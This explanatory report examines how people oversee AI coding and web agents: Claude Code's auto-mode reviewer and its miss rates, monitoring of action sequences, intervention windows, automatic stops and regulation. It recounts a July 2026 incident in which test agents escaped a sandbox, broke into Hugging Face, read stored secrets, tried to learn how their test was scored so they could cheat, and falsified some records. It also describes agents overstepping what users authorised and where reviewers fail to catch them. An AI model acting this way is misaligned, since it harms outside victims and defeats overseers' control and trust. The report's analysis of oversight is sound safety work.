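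According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common approval prompt in production shows a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in a study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of the reports, the user received a prompt but could not tell from it what the command would do. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and the study attributes much of that to the hundreds of prompts in a session.

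### Approving less, interrupting more

With experience, users of Claude Code check fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from people who had signed up since September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

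Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In robotaxi terms, they move from on-demand assistance to continuous monitoring. If they really are watching, they may supervise better than people who click through prompts.

The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. An agent that never pauses for approval also works in longer stretches, which gives users more time to interrupt each one. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

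An agent's own pauses also provide oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent that is confident but wrong will not ask for help, and neither will a robotaxi that misjudges its situation.

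## Automated checks that screen AI agents' actions for a human

A person supervising several AI agents can have an automated reviewer read the agents' actions, and then deal only with the ones it passes back. Anthropic has published more detail about auto mode, the reviewer in Claude Code, than most companies have about theirs. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

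In an article for Anthropic, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Suppose an engineer used to answer a prompt every 2 minutes, taking half a minute each time. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 2 / 0.5 + 1 = 5 agents. With nine times the neglect time, it gives 18 / 0.5 + 1 = 37. But Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding, usually runs three or four sessions at once. The formula probably overstates the gain because someone who returns after 18 minutes has more work to catch up on, so each interaction takes longer.

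### From action to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order in which the checks run:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do actions that match a rule the user set earlier, unless the rule is broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them afterwards in version control, which records changes to the code.
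3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, an AI model. This includes commands to the operating system, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
4. A fast filter answers "block" or "allow" in a single word, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent carries it out.
5. If the filter blocks the action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.

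The slower check receives the same text as the filter except for the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the filter's computation. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic uses careful reasoning only on the rest.

The reviewer applies more than 20 rules covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and interfering with other people's work. It then checks whether an exception applies and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. Anthropic reports that in one case inside the company, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer blocked the attempt.

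### What the reviewer receives

Auto mode gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A separate scan checks what the agent reads for such instructions and adds a warning when it finds them.

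Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Removing the results also removes facts the reviewer may need. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. By August 2026 Anthropic had begun to give the reviewer selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

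### Refusals and the handover to a person

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore has to try again, but the supervisor doesn't have to do anything. At the invented company described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about 400 retries a day instead of 400 warnings for a person to read.

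After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and returns to asking a person, or ends the program if it is running without an interface. A limit is necessary because each new attempt at a dangerous action is another chance for the reviewer to miss it. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure is likely lower.

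The limit of 20 can also stop a long, harmless session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions, possibly at night when nobody is there to respond.

At the software company Gusto, the automated reviewer refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone would produce the same 10% if sessions averaged only 26 harmless reviewed actions. We would need to know how many of the refusals were correct.

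### When an agent delegates to other agents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give each a part of the task. A subagent receives the parent agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so whatever the parent ordered looks as if the user had authorised it. Auto mode's reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words, and it can refuse the delegation.

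Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the same checks as the parent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its full history of actions, since something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but does not discard them. This last check is weaker than the one at the start because the subagent has already acted and the parent agent decides what to do about the warning.

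Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these checks. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of about 600 tasks, tests whether limits on an agent's authority survive when several agents share the work. Each task assigns the agents work and forbids about three actions, such as changing a live system or sending data outside. Nearly all of the forbidden actions are irreversible. None of the tasks contains hostile text, so attacks don't cause any overstepping.

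### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

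The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate means 9 of the 52 were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is far more precise because it is based on 10,000 actions.

The slower check can release actions that the filter blocked, but it cannot catch ones that the filter let through because it never receives them. In these tests, it cancelled about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the real overreach and 4% of the invented leaks that the filter had caught. Anthropic could tell it to release fewer actions, but then more harmless ones would stay blocked, the same trade-off as with a warning threshold.

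In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

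Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched all checks off, and "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully. Testers in a later Anthropic study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so few people may read prompts that carefully.

The reviewer has changed since Anthropic published these figures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about its surroundings. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better information and how much from a stricter reviewer.

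Another outside test provides little evidence about auto mode's effect, because the agents resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, compared with 0.09% without auto mode. The test provides clearer evidence for the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19% of the time without the reviewer and 5.8% with it.

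### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

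These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not publish how often it flags sessions in each mode. If, for example, it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode, which would reverse the ranking.

People also choose their mode to suit the work. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, where serious harm can happen. If many users do this, manual sessions will look worse however good the approvals are. Sessions in auto mode may run longer, which would make auto mode look worse because a longer session has more time to go wrong. Assigning the mode at random would settle the question, but companies might reasonably refuse to do so on live systems.

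### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope of the request was not. For example, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also runs other people's jobs with similar names. A fixed rule identifies the jobs the user meant by ticket, owner and part of the system, and changing anything else counts as dangerous.

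The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes (20%).

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without review, and 51 of the missed actions were such edits. Among the actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that were permitted (32%).

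Different definitions of a dangerous action explain more of the gap. Anthropic's 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues counted every action outside the authorised set, including ones that a user might never have noticed or minded.

The choice of tasks also affects the miss rate. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and the facts that distinguish them, such as who owns a job, often appear only in tool results that the reviewer does not receive. They describe the two miss rates as measurements of different workloads that do not contradict each other. An engineer whose agents write code in a private project probably works in conditions closer to Anthropic's, while one whose agents clean up shared servers is closer to those of Ji and colleagues.

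The 81% miss rate has its own weaknesses. Deleting old stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the rate would be 64%. An AI model decided which actions were out of bounds, and it agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 cases. Ji and colleagues also ran each task only once, in or before April 2026, so the test predates Anthropic's later changes. Still, auto mode helped only a little. The agent completed 42 tasks safely with it and 38 with no checks.

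In the same test, the reviewer became stricter when the tasks moved from low-stakes to high-stakes systems. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

### Judging an action by its effects

Giving the reviewer more information can reduce both errors. A command to rebuild a program may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. A reviewer that receives only the command cannot tell which it will do.

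*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that tries out each command an agent issues. Caper saves the state of an isolated copy of the project, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what changed. A model then reads a short report of the effects and allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

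The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a file that the user wanted to keep. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. The file was lost or damaged in 72% of the dangerous tasks with no approval step, 63% under auto mode and 8% with Caper, which blocked 1% of the harmless versions. The test ran auto mode with an agent and a reviewer from companies other than Anthropic, so the 63% is evidence about auto mode's design more than about Anthropic's product.

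Wu and colleagues also tested Caper's reviewing model with only text. When the model received the whole conversation instead of just the command, harm fell from 44% to 18% of dangerous tasks, but false blocks rose from 52% to 62% of the matching harmless tasks. When it received the observed effects as well as the conversation, harm fell to 8% and false blocks to 1%.

Caper can't safely try out actions whose effects leave the isolated copy, such as sending an email. Neither benchmark in the study included an attacker who had adapted to the system, and Wu and colleagues built one of the benchmarks themselves. On the other, which has 682 tasks from different researchers, the improvement was smaller but still clear. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval, 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

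### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Some harm comes from many actions that are each acceptable on their own. For example, an agent trying to cut a company's cloud bill might switch off old backups over several hours. A reviewer could reasonably allow each one, but after the fortieth the company may have no backups left.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company changed its monitoring in July 2026, after a model it had trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and worked on the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission. It also added "trajectory-level monitoring", which assesses what outcome a whole sequence of actions is working towards. It then restored limited access, with more visibility and control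 for users.

Auto mode's reviewer also receives the agent's earlier actions, but it uses them to decide whether to allow the next one. Its count of refusals is a crude check on the sequence, and an agent whose actions are all allowed never triggers it.

Reading the whole sequence of actions takes more computation than checking each action alone. A monitor that rereads the full record after each of 200 actions processes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 entries. Checking only after every 20 actions reduces this to 1,100, but the agent may take up to 19 more actions before the monitor sees the one that should have raised the alarm.

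A monitor can also read a session after it has ended. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an OpenAI system that reads the full record of internal agent sessions, rates the severity of each within 30 minutes of the session ending, and alerts staff to possible problems. The record includes the agent's reasoning and tool results, which auto mode does not show its reviewer. Reasoning can reveal a harmful plan behind actions that look harmless, while a reviewer that judges only actions can catch an agent whose written reasoning hides its aims. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary.

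### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

An agent and a reviewer that run on the same model may misread a request in the same way. For example, both might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, and the reviewer would then let the agent do it. Auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system, and Ji and colleagues used the same model as the agent.

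Anthropic's error rates are consistent with the worry that the agent and reviewer share blind spots, but they don't prove it. The reviewer missed 17% of real overreach by Claude and only 5.7% of the invented data leaks, which may have been easier to recognise. The reviewer also blocked 89% of planted commands in the tester study, but this is weak evidence either way because those commands were not the agent's own mistakes.

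The reviewer has some independence even when it runs on the same model as the agent, because it works from different instructions, does not receive the agent's arguments and has no task to finish.

Using another company's model as the reviewer would not remove every blind spot it shares with the agent. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the agent came from Z.ai and auto mode's reviewer from OpenAI, but most of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm because the reviewer did not receive the information it needed. A different model might help more when the reviewer has the information but misjudges it, as with misread consent. Researchers could test this by giving the same set of real agent mistakes to reviewers built on several models and comparing how many each missed. Neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues report such a comparison.

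### Helping a person check the result

Even after an automated reviewer has screened an agent's actions, the supervisor still has to judge whether the finished work is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company, 12 per study, checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

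In the opening study, the agent's display listed every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

The next study compared three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a written summary linked to screenshots, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and a list of the assumptions the agent had made, they recognised 65%, but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed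 reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the matching steps and compared this display with the ordinary one. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but accepted all 24 right answers with the new display and 22 with the ordinary one.

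When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, the size of that difference is uncertain. The display may have contributed to the higher confidence, because the researchers wrote its checklists by hand from the agent's record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green tick beside it.

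## Whether a person can step in before an AI agent's action takes effect

A supervisor who reviews an agent's finished work can still correct a wrong calculation but cannot recall an email the agent has sent. To prevent harm from actions that cannot be undone, the supervisor has to step in before they take effect.

### The time budget

A person who intervenes has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. All four steps have to fit inside the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a harmful action to the point where nobody can undo it:

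noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ intervention window

Suppose an alert takes 2 minutes to reach an engineer, who needs 5 minutes to work out what the agent is doing, 1 minute to decide and 1 minute to stop it. Nine minutes is quick enough to interrupt an agent that is spending an hour copying a database to the wrong place, but far too slow to stop one that deletes the database with a single command.

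While the person responds, the other agents keep working:

actions before the stop = number of agents × response time / time between one agent's actions

People in the Coventry experiment took 13 seconds on average to respond to a stopped car. If 50 agents each act every 2 seconds, they take 50 × 13 / 2 = 325 actions in that time. If only one agent has gone wrong, 6 or 7 of those actions come from it and the rest are harmless. All 325 matter if the agents share a fault, such as a bad instruction sent to all of them.

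Thirteen seconds is also optimistic for agents, because the people in that experiment only had to hand a car to somebody else. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who received a log of the agent's earlier steps took a median of 39 seconds to judge one request, during which the 50 agents would take 975 actions.

The length of the window depends mostly on whether someone can reverse the action:

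- **Reversible:** an agent rewrites a file in a project under version control. Anyone can restore the old version tomorrow, so the window lasts for days, though undoing the change gets harder as other people build on it.
- **Delayed:** an agent schedules a newsletter to 40,000 customers for 9 a.m. Cancelling costs nothing until 9 a.m. and achieves nothing afterwards.
- **Irreversible:** an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company. The first sign of trouble may be the email itself, which leaves no window at all, so only a check before the action can help.

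A faster response therefore makes little difference at either extreme. With the file, a slow response is enough, and with the email even a 1-second response is too late. Response time decides the outcome in cases like the newsletter, or when harm builds up over many actions.

Whether an action is reversible can also change. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, but not if the agent has already deleted the backup.

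### Automated trading

Software was trading stocks at machine speed long before AI agents came into use. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. Knight lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $2.2 million if someone had stopped the software after 13 seconds.

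Knight had more than 45 minutes to step in, because the warnings began before the orders did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found that the firm had ignored dozens of error messages before the orders began, according to the news report *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

Once trading started, Knight Capital's staff tried to find the fault while orders kept going out. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes one attempted fix that made things worse, in which staff who did not yet understand the problem removed new software from the servers where it was working properly. To shut down the whole order system, they would have needed to know only that stopping was safe.

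Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but the tool was not linked to the system that sent orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, explains that orders therefore did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule. One lesson in the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

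Exchanges use automatic halts for the whole market too. Under current US rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. In March 2020, falls of 7% triggered halts on four days.

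Regulators and exchanges chose the thresholds in advance, so nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified while it is happening. The halt then gives people 15 minutes to understand what is going on. The noticing, deciding and acting in the time budget are automated, and people do the understanding afterwards.

A market-wide halt would not have stopped Knight, because one firm can lose a large sum in individual shares without moving the whole index by 7%. A limit has to measure the thing that goes wrong, and its threshold has to be sensible. China introduced halts in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%, and they closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Critics said the halts caused some of the selling, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator withdrew them within the week.

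### The Hugging Face incident, hour by hour

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

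The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| When | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server, which failed | Found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and rebuilt it; resumed the tests on 7 July |
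| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the public internet | Nothing |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from Hugging Face | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Copied Hugging Face's private code | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent system that it could not yet identify |
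| 19 July, 12:03 | Behaved unusually inside OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | Linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

Machine speed does not explain why nobody stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. They had internet access for more than 76 hours before they obtained any of its internal data. Even the attack was not especially fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count as 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person could have stopped the test at any time in those days if they had known there was a reason to.

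The amount of activity was a bigger obstacle. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading every message and file at half a minute each would take one person more than 580 hours. The investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

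After the June alert, staff correctly traced the activity to the test but did not see it as a reason to stop. In July they took the compromised server offline on the day they investigated it. But they resumed testing two days later, and within about another day the agents were back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

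Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had detected it earlier that week, largely with its own AI. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

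Speed mattered more once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they went from running commands on one machine to administrative control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff made the first stop 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys. One agent solved its test three minutes before staff began to shut the tests down.

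OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for its most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they looked for a reason to stop. The rule would probably have paused the June test, because the alert was real. The drawback is more interrupted work, since any false alarm that staff cannot clear in half an hour also stops a test.

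OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues examined records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read.

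### Could anyone manage agents like air traffic?

Unlike a pager, which gives people time only after the first sign of trouble, a traffic forecast gives them time before it. Whether anyone could forecast trouble among AI agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. The table applies the six conditions that make air traffic manageable to the first and last of these.

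| Condition | Agents inside one organisation | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows where every unit is | Possible if all agents run on logged company systems; agents that staff start privately are missing | No, since a website may not know whether a visitor is an agent |
| Units declare plans and follow them | Partly, because an agent can list its steps but may change them when one fails | No, because there is no common place to file a plan |
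| Units have a maximum speed | Only if the company sets one | Each service can limit only the requests it receives |
| Everyone follows the same rules | Yes, if the company writes and enforces them | Only within services that impose their own |
| Someone has authority, and units obey | The company has the authority, but OpenAI's agents got round its controls | A victim can block another company's agents but cannot switch them off |
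| There is time to act and a safe action | Often, since most agents can pause safely | Less often, since the victim may learn of the plan only from its effects |

A single organisation could meet most of the conditions with effort. It would struggle most with declared plans, because people use agents so that nobody has to specify the steps. Instead of a full plan, the organisation could ask an agent to declare only which systems it will use, for how long and how heavily, and to get approval before using any others. A drone operator does something similar when it reserves a block of airspace for a few minutes.

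Agents from several organisations could meet the conditions if they worked on a shared platform that required registration and enforced limits. Reid and colleagues write that controls move out of the deploying organisation's reach as agents cross more boundaries. Someone would therefore have to run the platform and have the power to exclude an agent, and nobody has that power on the open internet.

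Congestion occurs when too many agents use one resource at the same time. Suppose a company's 50 agents share an account with a supplier whose system accepts 600 requests a minute. Each agent normally sends 10 a minute, for a total of 500. If all 50 start a job that needs 20 requests a minute, they send 1,000 and the system rejects 400. Agents that retry immediately add to the next minute's requests.

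The company can forecast this without watching any of the agents, as easily as an air traffic manager forecasts a crowded sector. If ten agents do the heavy job while the other 40 continue as normal, the 50 agents send 10 × 20 + 40 × 10 = 600 requests, which is exactly the limit.

Because the agents share an account, the supplier also cannot tell which one sent a request, so it can only block all 50. OpenAI had likewise given many of its test agents the same login for the server that supplied their software. When the server failed on 4 July under sustained heavy use, the failure was easier to notice than the agents' actions that caused it, and it led staff to the intrusion within a day.

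Two agents conflict when they need the same thing for incompatible purposes, such as when one rebuilds a database while another writes to it. Software usually prevents this by letting only one agent use the database at a time. The agents in the July incident developed their own rules for avoiding conflicts, and Wijk and colleagues found labels such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP on the message board. A supervisor would want agents to coordinate like that in a channel that people can read and close.

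### Measures that do not depend on a fast response

A company can give the person more time to step in, or limit how much harm the agent can do in that time, rather than hurrying the person.

If an agent has to wait for confirmation before an irreversible action, a person can decide before the action does harm, whether that takes 13 seconds or an hour. This is practical if few actions need confirmation. The invented company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day could not have people read them all, but if 100 are irreversible, a person could judge those in 65 minutes at 39 seconds each. If half of the day's 10 dangerous actions are among them, 1 request in 20 is dangerous instead of 1 in 10,000, and people are better at spotting danger when it is less rare. However, the company has to sort actions correctly beforehand, and the person can still approve a bad one.

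Delaying an action's effect can give a person time to step in. A 10-minute hold on outgoing email is long enough for an engineer who takes 9 minutes to respond, but only if something alerts the engineer as soon as the email joins the queue. An engineer who gets no alerts and checks the queue once an hour would see only about one in six bad emails before they were sent.

Undo periods give people more time to reverse an action after it happens. For example, a deleted file might stay recoverable for 30 days. Undo periods don't help when information leaks, because a company can't take back a document that a stranger has read, though it can change a stolen password. An agent with permission to permanently delete files can also end the undo period early, so someone else has to hold that permission.

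Limits on rate and spending cap the harm:

largest loss = spending allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the agents

An agent limited to spending $100 an hour can lose at most $550 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping the tests. Fifty such agents can lose $27,500 without any of them exceeding its limit. A total limit of $2,000 for the whole group holds the loss to that amount even if nobody notices for a month. However, it limits only spending. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have stayed within any dollar budget, and a limit on how many outside systems they could contact would have been more useful.

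An automatic stop halts agents when they cross a line, as trading halts do. For AI agents, it has to meet several conditions:

- It has to control the agents directly, which Knight's risk monitor did not do with orders.
- It has to be out of the agents' reach. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.
- It has to leave things in a safe state. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave some records in each place, so engineers group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.
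- It has to reach every copy of the agent and everything the agent has started.

OpenAI had trouble stopping all of the tests. Its staff began stopping them on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests across the whole company by type of test, agent or task.

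### Who should decide, and when

People who accept that nobody can review every action still disagree about what should replace review. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that machines enforce the law. They would register every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check each action, as it happens, against the laws and contracts that apply to it, and the agent's authority could be revoked at any moment. They object that ordinary law assigns responsibility slowly and after the fact. California, for example, filed its case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion that the case cites.

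Blycha and colleagues are right that courts cannot prevent harm that happens within seconds. But their enforcement software would be another automated reviewer that misses some violations and raises false alarms, and a legal standard such as "reasonable care" is harder to apply than a spending limit. They acknowledge that some participants will stay outside the framework, and they list empirical validation among the open questions. OpenAI's agents bypassed an automatically enforced rule against internet access. Registration would have shown Hugging Face sooner whose agents they were if the agents had identified themselves, but agents using stolen credentials would have had no reason to do so.

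The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers intervene or stop them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems built to work largely without people. They add that many agents may not count as high-risk, in which case most of the Act's duties do not apply to them, and that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the law may therefore not require a coding agent to have a stop button.

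A stop button can fail even where the law requires one. Someone has to press it in time, and the July incident shows that pressing it may not reach every copy. Reid and colleagues list failures that become possible when many agents interact, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents produce actions and output faster than people can meaningfully review them, but they blame the design of the systems more than human limits. They argue that testing before release cannot anticipate every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to judge its actions while it runs. They propose adding friction and giving people better information at important moments. The experiment with four kinds of approval prompt only partly supports this proposal.

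The disagreement between Mitchell and colleagues and Blycha and colleagues is about how much of the judgement can be written into rules in advance. It is easy to write a rule against sending customer records outside the company, but a person may have to decide whether a particular report contains customer records in disguised form. Rules suit actions that happen constantly and are easy to recognise, while human review is worth the delay when an action is rare and hard to classify.

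Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose matching supervision to the stakes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Their critical tier covers irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure, and the tier below it covers serious harm that people can recover from, such as faulty code going live. Content generation and scheduling are in the moderate tier, and work that people can easily check, such as finding information, is in the lowest. They warn that organisations are using low-tier safeguards for higher-tier work because deployment is moving faster than risk assessment.

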